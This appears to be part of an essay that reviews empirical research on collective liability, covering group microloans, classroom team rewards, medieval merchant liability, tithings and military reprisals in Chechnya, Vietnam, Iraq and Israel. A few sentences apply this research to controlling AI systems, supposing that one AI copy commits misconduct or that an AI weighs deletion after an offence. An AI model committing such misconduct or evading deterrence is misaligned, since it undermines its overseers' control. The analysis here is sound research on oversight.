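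Researchers worked with Green Bank, a rural bank in the Philippines that made small loans to women who ran their own businesses. The women repaid at weekly meetings in centres that typically started with 15 to 30 members, divided into groups of five. If one woman fell behind, the other four had to cover her debt, and if they failed, the whole centre became responsible. On the island of Leyte, the researchers randomly chose 80 of the bank's 169 centres. The bank ended joint liability there in three waves between August 2004 and May 2005 but kept the weekly meetings. No group complained, and the researchers often saw the women clap at the announcement.

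In a second trial, the bank expanded into new areas, where women knew the rules before they borrowed. The researchers randomly assigned 124 villages to joint liability, individual liability, or joint liability for the first loan only. The table shows how often borrowers still owed money when a loan fell due, and how much this changed under individual liability. The 95% margins of error are calculated from the published standard errors.

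| Borrowers | Average share of loans overdue | Change under individual liability |
|---|---|---|
| Existing clients on Leyte | 4.5% | +0.8 points (± 2.4) |
| Clients who joined later on Leyte | 16.8% | +1.3 points (± 3.7) |
| Clients in new villages | 12.2% | −1.8 points (± 5.1) |

All of these changes could be due to chance. The margins of error allow for a moderate rise in late payment, but the sums overdue were tiny. Existing clients had about 0.2% of their balance overdue at the due date, and individual liability changed that share by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points.

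Joint liability made the women watch and press each other more. In a survey on Leyte, women who had joined centres without joint liability knew less about how many payments other members had missed, and were worse at predicting who would miss one. Without joint liability, members also imposed smaller penalties on each other for offences such as lateness and missed payments. They were less likely to force someone out, although the bank's own staff became more likely to do so. Despite this weaker policing among members, repayment did not fall when the bank removed joint liability.

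One likely reason is that the women still repaid in front of their neighbours and wanted further loans. After the change, default rose among women with weaker social ties compared with similar women who stayed under joint liability, perhaps because they had less reputation to protect. Bank staff may also have taken over some of the policing. In the new villages, they spent about 90 minutes more per week collecting repayments at each individual-liability centre than at each joint-liability centre. The average across all centres was 108 minutes. On Leyte, they spent no more time than before.

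Joint liability also seems to have kept good borrowers away. Centres without it had about three more active borrowers, compared with an average of 15, and their new members reported less trouble repaying than new members elsewhere. A reliable borrower gains little from a guarantee and may have to repay others' loans.

*Group lending or individual lending?* (Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial with 1,148 poor women in 40 Mongolian villages. Fifteen villages got group loans, 15 got individual loans and ten got neither. Women formed their own groups and, unlike those in the Philippines, did not have to repay at public meetings. Repayment did not differ significantly between the two types of loan here either. But 91% of the individual loans had collateral, worth nearly 90% of the loan on average, while groups mainly put up joint savings worth 20%. The similar repayment could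 therefore mean that joint liability partly substituted for collateral.

The evidence of peer pressure in Mongolia is indirect. Women with access to group loans gave less money to relatives and friends, which Attanasio and colleagues interpret as a sign of discipline. Three of the researchers emphasise insurance instead in a later VoxDev article, *By allowing risk sharing, joint-liability lending can foster entrepreneurship among microcredit borrowers*. Women were more willing to borrow for a risky project when others would help them if it failed. The researchers suggest that fear of social sanctions, or careful choice of partners, kept the women from taking excessive risks.

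Giné and Karlan discuss two Indian cases that point in opposite directions. When one lender switched from individual to joint liability, borrowers missed fewer payments, but the lender also changed the interest rate and instalments. In the other, a Muslim organisation issued a fatwa telling Muslims to stop repaying their loans. People who had borrowed through several groups tended to default in the groups with more Muslims, where covering for the others would have cost them more. Either everyone repaid or nobody did in 80% of groups, but in only 20% of neighbourhoods. This suggests that the joint guarantee, and not just pressure from neighbours, led people who would have repaid individual loans to default, as Besley and Coate's model predicts.

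### Teams in the classroom

In the Good Behavior Game, a teacher divides a class into teams and gives a team a mark whenever one of its members breaks a rule, for instance by shouting. Teams with few enough marks win a reward, such as extra playtime. The teacher can usually see who misbehaved, but judges the whole team to give children a reason to restrain each other.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Randomized Controlled Trials of the Good Behavior Game* (2019) combined seven trials with 4,700 children and found that the game improved outcomes modestly, by 0.09 to 0.32 standard deviations. *Promoting Positive Behavior Using the Good Behavior Game* found a much stronger effect in 21 studies that compared the same pupils' behaviour with and without the game. The average Tau-U was 0.82, which means roughly that behaviour would be better in a randomly chosen session with the game than in one without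 it about nine times out of ten. The two measures are on different scales, but the randomised trials are probably the better guide to what an ordinary school could expect, because small studies tend to exaggerate effects.

Children might behave better under a group reward because they want the reward, or because the teacher has explained the rules and is watching closely, so even a large effect would not show that they policed each other. *Group contingency interventions with children*, a meta-analysis of research from 1980 to 2010, helps to separate these explanations. The average effect was 3.27 when each child earned a reward for his own conduct, 2.88 when the reward depended on the whole group, and 3.75 when everyone's reward depended on one child or a few. These averages come from different classrooms, and each rests on 8 to 35 results, so their ranking means little. Still, they are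 no evidence that rewarding children for the whole group's conduct works better than rewarding them individually.

A child who dislikes his classmates may also enjoy making them lose. Teachers commonly put such a child on a team of his own, which amounts to individual liability.

### Merchants who paid for their neighbours' debts

Medieval European merchants faced collective liability that they had not individually agreed to. In *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, Greif calls this arrangement the community responsibility system. If a merchant from Lucca borrowed money in Florence and went home without repaying, a Florentine court could ask Lucca's court to make him pay. If Lucca's court refused, Florence could seize the goods of any merchant from Lucca who was in the city.

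Town courts usually favoured their own citizens, but this threat gave Lucca's court a reason to rule against one. Suppose the debt, the interest and the cost of investigating came to 120. If merchants from Lucca had goods worth 60 in Florence and expected to earn 500 from future trade there, Lucca stood to lose 560 by protecting the debtor, so it would do better to pay Florence and recover the money from him. If its merchants had no goods there and expected to earn only 40, it would do better to refuse. Florence also had to value future trade more than the goods it could seize, or it would seize them all.

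Greif finds direct evidence of in-group policing in town charters. In Pontefract, Leeds and Great Yarmouth, a defaulter had to compensate any neighbour whose goods another town had seized over his debt. If he didn't, the town confiscated his property and expelled him. Some English boroughs paid the foreign creditor themselves and then demanded twice the sum from the debtor.

People also used the system in practice. Of 139 surviving letters on economic matters that the mayor of London wrote between 1324 and 1333, 59 mention community responsibility. Between 1280 and 1298, Florence was involved in 36 known disputes, seizures or stoppages of trade with as many as 25 cities. Students in Bologna asked for protection from seizure as early as 1155. The records contain less evidence of how often a home court made a debtor pay, because a debt settled quietly left little trace.

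Two honest courts could disagree about whether a merchant had repaid a debt. Florentines could profit by inventing debts if Lucca paid every claim, and Lucca could deny real debts if Florence never retaliated. Greif argues that occasional retaliation was therefore unavoidable, but that towns limited the damage by resuming trade after a while. By the early fourteenth century, Florence usually gave foreign merchants a month to leave with their goods before it seized anything. This practice is close to the version of Fearon and Laitin's policing equilibrium in which victims hold reprisals in reserve.

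The system weakened as trade grew. In larger towns, people knew fewer of their fellow citizens, and outsiders could more easily pretend to belong. At the fair of St Ives in 1275, the court held merchants from Leicester liable for the debt of Thomas Coventry. The merchants swore that he had never been one of them. Soon afterwards Coventry appeared, admitted that he was from Leicester, and sued his accusers for damaging him with a false claim.

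Debtors also fled their home towns, so Florence signed at least 12 treaties between 1254 and 1298 that let cities detain each other's fugitives. Rich merchants had the most goods abroad to lose and could borrow on their own reputations, so Florence's elite helped negotiate an end to the system. In 1279, most cities in Tuscany and several other Italian regions agreed to abolish it.

England abolished collective liability for debts in 1275, but a statute of 1283 acknowledged that merchants had become poorer because they lacked a quick way to recover debts. This suggests collective liability had been useful until better courts could replace it. In Germany, where no ruler was strong enough to provide such courts, merchants could hire a lord with a private army to make a town pay. Frankfurt was involved in at least 229 such feuds between 1380 and 1433. Greif designed his model around this history,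 so the good fit between them doesn't independently test the model. However, the charters and letters do show towns disciplining their own members under threat from outsiders.

### Tithings, households and religious communities

Rulers have also used collective liability to control their own subjects. Under frankpledge, in much of medieval England, most ordinary men had to join a tithing, a group of about ten or sometimes a whole village. If a member committed a crime, the others had to bring him to court or pay a fine. Royal judges often fined tithings whose members had escaped. Those fines show that the threat often failed, but they don't show whether the neighbours had shielded the fugitive or could not catch him.

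The Chinese baojia system put similar duties on households. The Song dynasty introduced it in the eleventh century, and later governments revived it in various forms. Under the Qing dynasty, officials grouped households into units of ten, a hundred and a thousand, and neighbours could face punishment for failing to report a crime. Many local officials neglected the registers, powerful families stayed outside the system, and few people wanted to be headmen. Informing on a neighbour could provoke a reprisal, while a distant official might never discover that someone had kept quiet. Japan's colonial government in Taiwan ran a version with much closer police supervision and got more cooperation, though much of that may have been due to the policing.

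The Ottoman Empire let its main non-Muslim communities, later known as millets, run their own courts for matters such as marriage, and expected their leaders to help keep order and collect taxes. Many historians doubt that these arrangements formed a uniform system before the nineteenth century. When Greeks rebelled in 1821, the Orthodox patriarch, Gregory V, excommunicated the rebels, but the Ottoman authorities hanged him anyway. Other community leaders could reasonably conclude that disciplining their own people would not protect them.

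In Poland-Lithuania, each Jewish community had a governing council called a kahal, which collected the taxes that the state imposed on Jews as a group. A kahal could ban members from religious and business life, and it often controlled who could settle in the town. Russia later annexed much of the region and, from 1827, required kahals to supply army recruits. Many leaders used their power to protect better-off families and sent the poor instead, including children seized by hired kidnappers. The state got its recruits, but its demand left the communities bitterly divided and did not lead them to restrain anyone who had done wrong.

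### Collective penalties in Athens

According to Edward Jones, a classicist at Oxford, several scholars have explained Athenian collective penalties using the economic analysis of law. Lanni (2017), in *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens*, agrees that Athenians used these penalties mainly as a practical deterrent, not because they believed in inherited or shared guilt. But she argues that the aim of making members police each other explains only one form, the punishment of whole boards of magistrates, and that most of the others were meant to deter the offender directly.

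Boards of officials in ancient Greek cities were well placed to police themselves, because their members worked together and could see what their colleagues were doing. Rubinstein, in *Individual and Collective Liabilities of Boards of Officials*, finds penalties that apparently fell on every member, regardless of personal guilt, in many Greek states from the early archaic period to the second century BC and later. Their wide use suggests that Greek cities found them worthwhile, but it does not show that colleagues restrained each other. A city might also have fined the whole board because it could not tell which official had taken money.

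### What the cases of effective policing share

The medieval towns, the lending centres and, less certainly, the Greek boards had several things in common. Members could usually find out who had offended, and had ways to make him pay or exclude him. They could also end their own exposure by acting. A town that compensated the creditor got its merchants' goods back, and a group that covered a missed payment kept its access to loans. Members also had something to lose, since they wanted to keep trading or borrowing.

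Two of these conditions depend on the outsider. Gregory V had authority over his church and used it, but the Ottoman government punished him anyway. Under the baojia, informers took a risk and often gained little. Close ties between members could not make up for either problem. Meeting all the conditions also does not guarantee that collective liability is worthwhile, since the Philippine borrowers met them and repaid about as well without it.

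Many of these groups also had the advantage of choosing their members. The Mongolian women picked their own partners, and half of the women in treatment villages who never got a loan had not applied for one. Medieval towns were selective too, and an immigrant had to pay taxes for at least ten years to become a citizen of Venice, and for three in Genoa. Frankpledge and the baojia assigned people to groups largely by where they lived, and Athenians filled most boards by lot. These cases are closer parallels to a blanket restriction on AI systems, because the systems would not choose which others they had to answer for.

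The surviving records are selective too. Towns with valuable trade signed treaties and kept them, while a town that refused to pay and lost its few foreign customers may have left no record. Court rolls have the opposite bias, because clerks had no reason to record cases in which a tithing quietly stopped a thief.

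## Shelling and bombing of civilian areas in civil wars

Armies seldom pick their targets at random. Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas report in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011) that in 1969 American aircraft bombed South Vietnamese hamlets under full control of the Viet Cong, the communist rebels, about ten times as often as hamlets under full government control. If a researcher later found more rebels in the bombed hamlets, the bombing might have won them support, or they might already have been strong there. Terrain and ethnicity make the effect of bombing even harder to measure. Siroky and Dzutsati argue in *The Empire Strikes Back* (2015) that governments are more likely to use indiscriminate violence in forests and in areas where one local ethnic group predominates, because information about rebels is harder to get there. Both conditions may also help rebels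 survive, with or without shelling.

Comparing a place before and after a strike can mislead too. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, gives the example of Liakhovo, a Russian village under German occupation in the Second World War. After partisans destroyed a German convoy, German soldiers razed the village with tanks. The number of partisan bands in the region rose from 39 to 74 because the bands split in half when German violence made it too dangerous to gather in large groups. The increase could be mistaken for a backlash, but partisan attacks stayed low until the war turned against Germany in autumn 1943.

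### Shelled villages in Chechnya

Lyall looked for strikes whose targets had little to do with rebel activity and found them in Chechnya, where Russian gunners at two bases shelled villages between June 2000 and December 2005. Gunners at the Shali base, who did 71% of the shelling, followed a doctrine of harassment fire. They fired on random days and at random intervals, without evidence of enemy movement, to make rebels afraid to travel. Lyall attributes most of the strikes from the other base, Khankala, to accidents and drunkenness. One Russian commander said that soldiers get drunk, fire a few shells, claim combat pay and start drinking again.

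Two checks support the claim that the shelling was close to random. The strikes fell almost evenly across the days of the week. Eight characteristics of the villages, including population, poverty, altitude and the presence of a Russian garrison, were only slightly better than a coin toss at predicting which villages the gunners would hit.

Russian commanders might still have known something about particular villages that Lyall did not, so he paired each of 159 strikes with a similar village that the gunners had not hit. He matched the pairs on the eight characteristics and on the number of rebel attacks and Russian sweeps in the previous 90 days. For example, he paired Sharo-Argun, a poor mountain village of 540 people shelled on 5 June 2005, with Guni, a poor mountain village of 710. Neither had a garrison or had seen an attack or a sweep in those 90 days. The table gives the average number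 of rebel attacks per village.

| | 90 days before the strike | 90 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 | −29% |
| Similar villages, not shelled | 2.15 | 2.05 | −5% |

Attacks in the shelled villages fell by an average of 0.51 more than in the others, or 24% of their earlier level. Over all 159 strikes, this amounts to about 81 fewer attacks, with a 95% confidence interval of 28 to 136. The shelling killed at least 265 people, and Lyall estimates that the reduction in attacks saved the lives of about 71 Russian soldiers and allied militiamen.

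The rebels do not seem to have moved their attacks to neighbouring villages. Lyall compared 420 villages within five kilometres of shelled villages with 420 within five kilometres of villages that were not shelled. Attacks fell by about 7% near the shelled villages and 6% near the others.

### What could explain the drop

Lyall offers two explanations. Heavy violence can destroy the rebels' capacity to fight by driving away the people who feed, fund and join them. Lighter violence can turn the people who stay against the rebels, if they blame the rebels for bringing fire on the village. These villagers may then go over to the government, form their own militia or petition the fighters to stop. The second explanation involves a form of in-group policing, at least where the fighters are local.

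Lyall's data cannot distinguish between the two. They record when and where rebels attacked, but a full test would need detailed records of who joined the rebels, how fast they recruited and how fighters moved. Lyall acknowledges that no such records exist for Chechnya. The strikes killed fewer than two people each on average, so lost population is unlikely to explain the drop in attacks. But harassment fire is meant to keep rebels from moving, and attacks would also have fallen if fighters had stayed hidden for a few weeks. Strikes that killed people were associated with a drop in attacks, but the drop was not clearly larger when more people died.

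The shelling was nearly random, which makes this a good natural experiment but a poor test of in-group policing. If gunners fire on random days, villagers do not make themselves any safer by stopping a fighter. They might still restrain him if they mistook the shelling for a reprisal, but some clearly did not make that mistake. Villagers often petitioned the Russian authorities to cease fire and named drunkenness as the cause, taking this complaint to the army rather than the rebels.

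### Revenge that comes later or somewhere else

*Random or Retributive?* (Souleimanov and Siroky, 2016) argues that earlier researchers treated all indiscriminate violence as random and so missed how Chechens responded to different kinds. It uses ethnographic evidence from Chechen villages between 2001 and 2005 to compare random violence with retributive violence, in which an army punishes a village for something its people have done.

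After random violence, rebels waited at least six months and then attacked in the same area. They had no reason to spare the area, because they did not expect the army's next strike to depend on what they did there. After retributive violence, they waited at least nine months and attacked elsewhere. Fighters and avengers from the punished village wanted to hit back without bringing another reprisal on their own community.

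A researcher who counts attacks in the shelled village for 90 days would miss both reactions. Lyall did check whether resentment might build up slowly, and found that rebels were most likely to make their first attack within two weeks of a strike, after which the likelihood fell. But he checked only the first attack, so a wave of revenge seven months later would hardly affect his result, especially in villages where rebels attacked regularly anyway. Lyall also expected any reaction to come close to home, because Chechen rebels were organised by village and seldom raided across districts, but the avengers Souleimanov and Siroky describe did not follow that pattern.

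Ethnographic evidence is useful for explaining why particular men waited or travelled before they attacked, but less suited to estimating how many attacks there would have been without the army's violence. The reply therefore gives good reason to think the drop in attacks Lyall measured was temporary, but it does not show that the delayed attacks cancelled it out. Lyall warned against drawing conclusions about a war's outcome from 90-day windows.

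The fighters who travelled elsewhere were responding to the threat against their village, as supporters of collective punishment would predict. Their neighbours may have pressed them to go, or they may have decided on their own. Either way, the punishment protected the army only near the punished village.

### Bombed hamlets in Vietnam

Kocher and colleagues found that American bombing in South Vietnam strengthened the rebels. One of the researchers was Kalyvas, who had argued that indiscriminate violence gives people no reason to obey. They used data on more than 10,000 hamlets from July to December 1969. American advisers had regularly rated each hamlet on a five-point scale from full government control to full Viet Cong control. The researchers combined these ratings with the location of almost every American air strike, and counted a hamlet as bombed if a strike had targeted a point within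 two kilometres of its centre.

They first compared hamlets that had the same rating in July. Among hamlets then under full Viet Cong control, 74% of those bombed in September were still under full Viet Cong control in December, compared with 51% of the others. Among hamlets under moderate Viet Cong control in July, about 39% of those bombed were contested or under government control by December, compared with nearly 50% of the others.

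American planners may have bombed hamlets where they expected the Viet Cong to gain ground anyway. Kocher and colleagues therefore matched bombed hamlets with others that had similar populations, wealth, terrain and earlier ratings. In this comparison, bombing made a contested hamlet about 9 percentage points more likely to be under Viet Cong control in December. Matching can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as an offensive that only the planners knew about.

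To deal with that problem, they also used an instrument, meaning a variable linked to the outcome only through its effect on bombing. Their instrument was the ratings from July and August, which helped to predict where the Americans would bomb in September. This works only if those ratings have no other connection with control in December, once the September rating is taken into account. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, think this condition is unlikely to hold. The results also seem too large to be true. One version implies that being bombed moved a hamlet more than nine points towards the Viet Cong, on a scale from 1 to 5. The matched comparison is more believable.

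### A rounding rule that sent bombers to some hamlets

Dell and Querubin found a better source of near-random variation. From mid-1969, a mainframe computer combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security rating. Because it rounded intermediate scores to whole numbers, a hamlet with 4.49 on one component could get a worse rating than an almost identical hamlet with 4.5. Planners saw only the final rating and used it as one factor in deciding where to bomb.

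Hamlets just below a rounding threshold should differ from those just above it only in their rating, and the two groups were similar before they were rated. In the following quarter, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near populated areas was 5.4 percentage points higher just below the threshold than just above it, compared with an average of 28%. There was no such gap during a trial period in 1969, when the computer calculated ratings but nobody sent them to planners. Dell and Querubin also found no sign that the ratings directly affected the movement of ground troops.

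The next table shows their estimates of how an average level of bombing (strikes in 26% of months) changed conditions compared with no bombing. The 95% margins of error are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Average | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The village had an active Viet Cong guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 (± 22) |
| The Viet Cong's political branch was active | 25% | +25 (± 20) |
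| The Viet Cong extorted residents | 27% | +23 (± 21) |
| The Viet Cong attacked local forces, officials or civilians in a given month | 16% | +9 (± 9) |
| The village government collected taxes | 70% | −25 (± 23) |

The direction of these effects is clearer than their size. The rounding thresholds changed the share of months with strikes by only about 4 percentage points over the rest of the war, so the table shows effects for a change roughly six times larger than the one Dell and Querubin could observe. The estimate for attacks, the outcome closest to Lyall's, is the least certain, and the rise could be due to chance. The estimates apply to hamlets that planners bombed because of a slightly worse rating. Planners would have bombed targets on which they had good intelligence regardless of the rating, and the effects there may have been different.

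The increase in guerrilla squads is the best evidence of a solidarity response, because these squads consisted of part-time fighters from the village. The Viet Cong had therefore gained local recruits and not just moved troops around. Some may have joined under pressure, because extortion also rose. But RAND Corporation interviews with 2,400 defectors and prisoners suggest that grievances mattered. Volunteers were more likely than forced recruits to report grievances against the government, such as the killing of a relative, although they were also more likely to report economic hardship.

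### Leaflets that asked villagers to act

Some American commanders tried to make villagers restrain the rebels. One leaflet showed a flattened village with the warning "if you support the Viet Cong, your village will look like this". Another told people to protect their lives by asking the Viet Cong to leave. These threats made collective punishment conditional on what villagers did, so villagers had a reason to act if they believed it would save them.

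Villagers had little basis for believing the leaflets. Aircraft dropped them from high altitude and the wind could carry them for many kilometres, so villagers often could not tell whether a warning was meant for them. Half the bombs from a common type of bomber landed more than 447 feet from the target. The rules also allowed American forces to attack a village without warning if anyone fired from in or near it, even if most of its people wanted the gunman to leave.

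Unarmed farmers could not easily expel armed guerrillas. Kocher and colleagues point out that a villager cannot protect himself from bombing by changing sides on his own. He needs enough neighbours to join him in confronting the guerrillas, or some way to persuade the guerrillas to change their tactics.

Dell and Querubin found that bombing one village had little effect on those nearby, and any effect tended to strengthen the Viet Cong there too. They found little sign that the threat of being bombed next turned villages against the Viet Cong.

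They also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The US Army commanded one region and relied on heavy firepower. The Marines commanded the other, where they placed small units in villages and put more effort into schools, roads and medical care. The Viet Cong were less active on the Marine side, and residents there had a better opinion of both the Americans and their own government. The two services may have differed in other ways, but the comparison fits the bombing results.

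### Why Chechnya and Vietnam might differ

Kocher and colleagues suggest two reasons why their results differ from Lyall's. Chechen rebels fought in small groups tied to their villages, so their neighbours may have been able to pressure or resist them. The Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and support from outside the village, which made them harder for villagers to influence.

The other reason is that the researchers measured different things. Rebels who fully control a village have little reason to attack anyone there, so a drop in attacks can mean that they have taken control. This is why Kocher and colleagues measured control. The difference in measures could explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it if Dell and Querubin are right that bombing probably increased attacks as well.

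In *Repression Works (Just Not in Moderation)* (2023), the political scientist Yuri Zhukov proposed a third explanation, that government violence increases rebel activity at low and moderate levels but suppresses it at extreme ones. For example, a rebel group would grow if the army killed five fighters a month but its brutality led ten villagers to join. The group would shrink if the army killed 40 a month and only 20 villagers dared to join, even though more people would have reason to hate the government. Zhukov found support for such a threshold in data from Chechnya and in an analysis of conflicts in 71 countries.

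The theory fits the broad course of the Chechen war. Lyall reports that Russia kept nearly 80,000 soldiers in an area the size of New Jersey, and that the number of active rebels fell from at least 10,000 at the start to between 500 and 750 in 2005. The theory fits Vietnam less easily. American forces dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every resident of South Vietnam, and bombing still increased Viet Cong activity. Zhukov found that the threshold varies from one conflict to another. This could account for Vietnam, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, because whenever an army's violence fails, one can say it had not reached the threshold. He argues that extreme violence works because rebels run out of recruits, which does not require villagers to restrain anyone.

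### Who killed the civilians

In Iraq, people's reactions to civilian deaths depended on which side had caused them. *Who Takes the Blame?* (Condra and Shapiro, 2012) compared weekly attacks on the American-led Coalition with civilian deaths recorded by Iraq Body Count in the country's 104 districts from February 2004 to February 2009. Attacks on Coalition forces rose after those forces killed civilians. They fell after insurgents killed civilians while attacking Coalition or Iraqi government targets.

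Condra and Shapiro explain this pattern by the information civilians gave the Coalition. Soldiers had trouble recognizing insurgents and depended on local people to identify them. If residents punish whichever side has killed civilians, they tell soldiers less after a Coalition killing and more after an insurgent one. Heavy fighting alone is unlikely to explain the pattern, because aggressive Coalition operations would tend to weaken the insurgents as well as kill more civilians, and so would probably be followed by fewer attacks, not more.

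The reactions lasted less than four weeks, according to a 2010 draft by Condra and Shapiro, and varied by area. In Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular, attacks did not fall after insurgents killed civilians. Results for districts with mixed populations are harder to interpret. According to the published abstract, Coalition killings did not lead to more attacks there, but according to the introduction, the overall pattern was strongest in such areas.

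Shaver and Shapiro (2016), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, tested the explanation with declassified records of tips to Coalition forces. Tips fell after government forces accidentally killed civilians and rose after insurgents did. Chance partly determines where bullets and shrapnel go, so two similar clashes can kill very different numbers of bystanders. Shaver and Shapiro used this variation to separate the effect of the deaths from that of the fighting.

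Reporting an insurgent to the army is in-group policing, so data on these reports are more direct evidence of such policing than any count of attacks. Civilian deaths caused by the army led to fewer reports. People may have kept quiet out of anger, or because they no longer felt safe approaching soldiers. Since the killings were accidental, they are also weak evidence of what happens when an army openly harms people to make them talk. American troops near the village of Dhuluaya did this when they bulldozed farmers' fruit groves. According to a local delegation, an officer explained, "you know who is in the resistance and you do not tell us". Condra and Shapiro do not report whether anyone informed afterwards.

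In Afghanistan, the reaction to Coalition killings seems to have been stronger or longer-lasting than in Iraq. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Shapiro said that avoiding two incidents with civilian casualties meant one fewer attack in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. But Afghans responded less evenly than Iraqis to harm from the two sides. Dell and Querubin cite a study by Lyall, Blair and Imai in which harm by the American-backed side increased Afghans' support for the Taliban, while harm by the Taliban did not reduce it by as much.

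Blame can also shift without new violence. *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties* (Condra and Shapiro, 2014) mentions later work in which telling people that their country suffered more violence than its neighbours could reduce their support for violent groups. This makes Lyall's second explanation more plausible, although disapproving of a militia is much safer than confronting it.

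### Did civilians restrain the fighters?

None of these studies of attacks or territorial control recorded civilians stopping, expelling or reporting a fighter. The tips from Iraq are the closest to a direct measure of this, and civilians gave fewer tips after the army had killed people. The fighters Souleimanov and Siroky studied moved their attacks elsewhere out of concern for their villages, but did not stop attacking.

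In at least some of the cases where violence weakened rebels, it did so because civilians fled. Lyall describes how massive shelling in Dinh Tuong province frightened villagers into moving to government camps, even though many hated the Americans, and this broke up the Viet Cong's support networks. These people neither rallied to the rebels nor restrained them. Flight may have been less common elsewhere in South Vietnam. Dell and Querubin found no clear effect of bombing on hamlet populations, though their estimate is imprecise. Similarly, if people switched off every copy of an AI model after one copy's misconduct, the misconduct would stop whether or not the copies tended to restrain each other, so people couldn't conclude from this that they did.

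Civilians have sometimes acted against fighters. Lyall mentions villagers who petitioned rebels to stop in Vietnam, Sudan and occupied France, villages that switched to the French side in Algeria, and local defence forces in Guatemala, Kenya and Mozambique. He cites these examples to show that such resistance is possible, so they don't show how often it follows an army's violence. In some cases the army also left people little choice. Guatemala's army forced hundreds of thousands of men into village patrols and treated those who refused as suspected guerrillas, so the men were threatened individually as well as through any threat to their village.

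Some Chechens also fought jihadist rebels. One important reason was that the rebels had killed their relatives, and local custom called for revenge. As in Iraq, these civilians were responding to what the fighters had done to them, not to punishment from outside.

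## Punishing the families and neighbours of attackers

An army that knows who carried out an attack can punish the attacker's family instead of shelling his district. In June 2001, Sa'id al-Hutri blew himself up in Tel Aviv and killed 21 Israelis. On 23 October, Israeli soldiers demolished his house in the West Bank town of Qalqilya. It was Israel's first punitive demolition of the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising of 2000–2005.

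The demolition could not hurt al-Hutri, and most later demolitions did little to the suspects either. Fallah (2023) reports in *No, Punitive House Demolition Does Not Reduce Suicide Bombing* that 47% of the suspects were dead and 32% were in prison when the army destroyed their houses. The people who lost their homes were mainly relatives. Israel's deterrence argument therefore depends on attackers caring what happens to their families. Demolitions could also lead families to stop a son or brother before he attacked.

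An AI system that expected people to delete it after an offence would be in a similar position to the bomber. Only a threat to other systems it cared about could still deter it.

### Demolitions and suicide bombings

In *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (2015), Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor compared two kinds of house demolition. The army carried out 628 punitive demolitions of the homes of people it linked to attacks. In 2004 and 2005, it also carried out what the researchers call precautionary demolitions, destroying 1,172 houses because of their location, for instance near the Egyptian border or beside roads that Israeli settlers used. It did not accuse the residents of these houses of anything.

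They counted the suicide bombers from each of 16 Palestinian districts in each month from October 2000 to December 2005, a total of 150 bombers. They tested whether fewer came from a district in the month after demolitions there, allowing for lasting differences between districts and for changes from year to year. The table shows their main estimates and one from Fallah's reanalysis. Each row is for an increase of one standard deviation in demolitions, which is about two punitive or eight precautionary demolitions in a district in one month. The 95% intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

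| Demolitions | Change in suicide bombers the next month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive, Benmelech and colleagues | −12% | −18% to −5% |
| Punitive, Fallah | −4% | −17% to +11% |
| Precautionary, without Rafah | +49% | +10% to +106% |
| Precautionary, with Rafah | +15% | −6% to +41% |

Even if the first estimate is right, the effect was small. An average district produced about one bomber every seven months, so a 12% reduction amounts to about one fewer bomber for every 120 houses demolished. The effect also faded after a month, and demolitions elsewhere in the same region had no clear effect. This is odd for a deterrent, because the policy applied everywhere and did not lapse after a month. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that bombers may have been short-sighted, or that seeing the ruins humiliated people into inaction.

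They explain the contrast between the two kinds of demolition with Kalyvas's argument that indiscriminate violence gives people a grievance but no reason to obey. Only a punitive demolition depended on what somebody in the household had done.

However, the evidence for a backlash is weaker than the 49% estimate makes it seem. The result depends on leaving out Rafah, a town on the Egyptian border where more than half of the precautionary demolitions took place. Only 28 bombers attacked in 2004 and 2005 combined, so a few attacks could change the result considerably. Almost all the precautionary demolitions were in the Gaza Strip, whereas most punitive ones were in the West Bank, so the two estimates cover different places as well as different policies.

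### Arrests in the same months

Fallah argues that the apparent deterrent effect of punitive demolitions came from other events. In spring 2002, the Israeli army invaded the main West Bank cities. Arrests rose from an average of 180 a month before the invasion to 485 a month after it, and the army destroyed bomb workshops. Suicide attacks fell from 14 in March to 3 in July, and punitive demolitions rose from 7 in June to 54 in December. An analysis that adjusts only for differences between years could credit the demolitions with a decline that the invasion caused.

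When Fallah adjusted for each month separately, the estimated effect of punitive demolitions shrank and could easily be due to chance. From May 2002, ten more arrests in a district were associated with roughly 15–19% fewer bombers from that district the next month. Benmelech and colleagues had no arrest figures for individual districts, so they could not make this comparison.

Fallah concludes that punitive demolitions had no deterrent effect, but the interval in the table still includes the original 12% reduction. The reanalysis makes the original result unreliable, but it doesn't show that the true effect is zero. In a 2021 interview, *Do Israeli Policies Deter Violence?*, Klor himself described the evidence on demolitions as mixed.

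Fallah also cites a study of 101 suicide attacks in which revenge was the main motive of 71 bombers. The prospect of their family losing a house may not deter people who are ready to die for revenge. But the study includes only people who went ahead with an attack, so it cannot show whether others gave up the idea for their family's sake.

In 2005, an Israeli military committee judged punitive demolitions ineffective, and the defence minister halted them. Israel resumed them in 2014. When human rights groups challenged the demolitions that year, the Supreme Court rejected the petition, relying partly on an early version of the study by Benmelech and colleagues.

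### How Palestinians reacted

If demolitions turned people against Israel, they might have made families less willing to cooperate with the army. Freedman and Klor (2022), in *When Deterrence Backfires*, looked for such a turn in opinion in 25 polls with about 30,000 Palestinian respondents. They treated support for peace negotiations and for Fatah, a relatively moderate party, as signs of moderation.

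An increase of one standard deviation in precautionary demolitions lowered each kind of support by about one percentage point or less. Punitive demolitions had no clear effect on either. Freedman and Klor conclude that Palestinians saw punitive demolitions as a selective penalty on attackers, even though relatives also lost their homes.

Their results do not establish this difference. The margin of error is wide enough that one punitive demolition could have reduced support for negotiations by three times as much as one precautionary demolition. When the researchers analysed both kinds together for 2004 and 2005, each punitive demolition in the previous four weeks was associated with a statistically significant fall of about 2.3 percentage points in support for negotiations. The association was no longer clear over eight or twelve weeks, and support for Fatah did not also fall.

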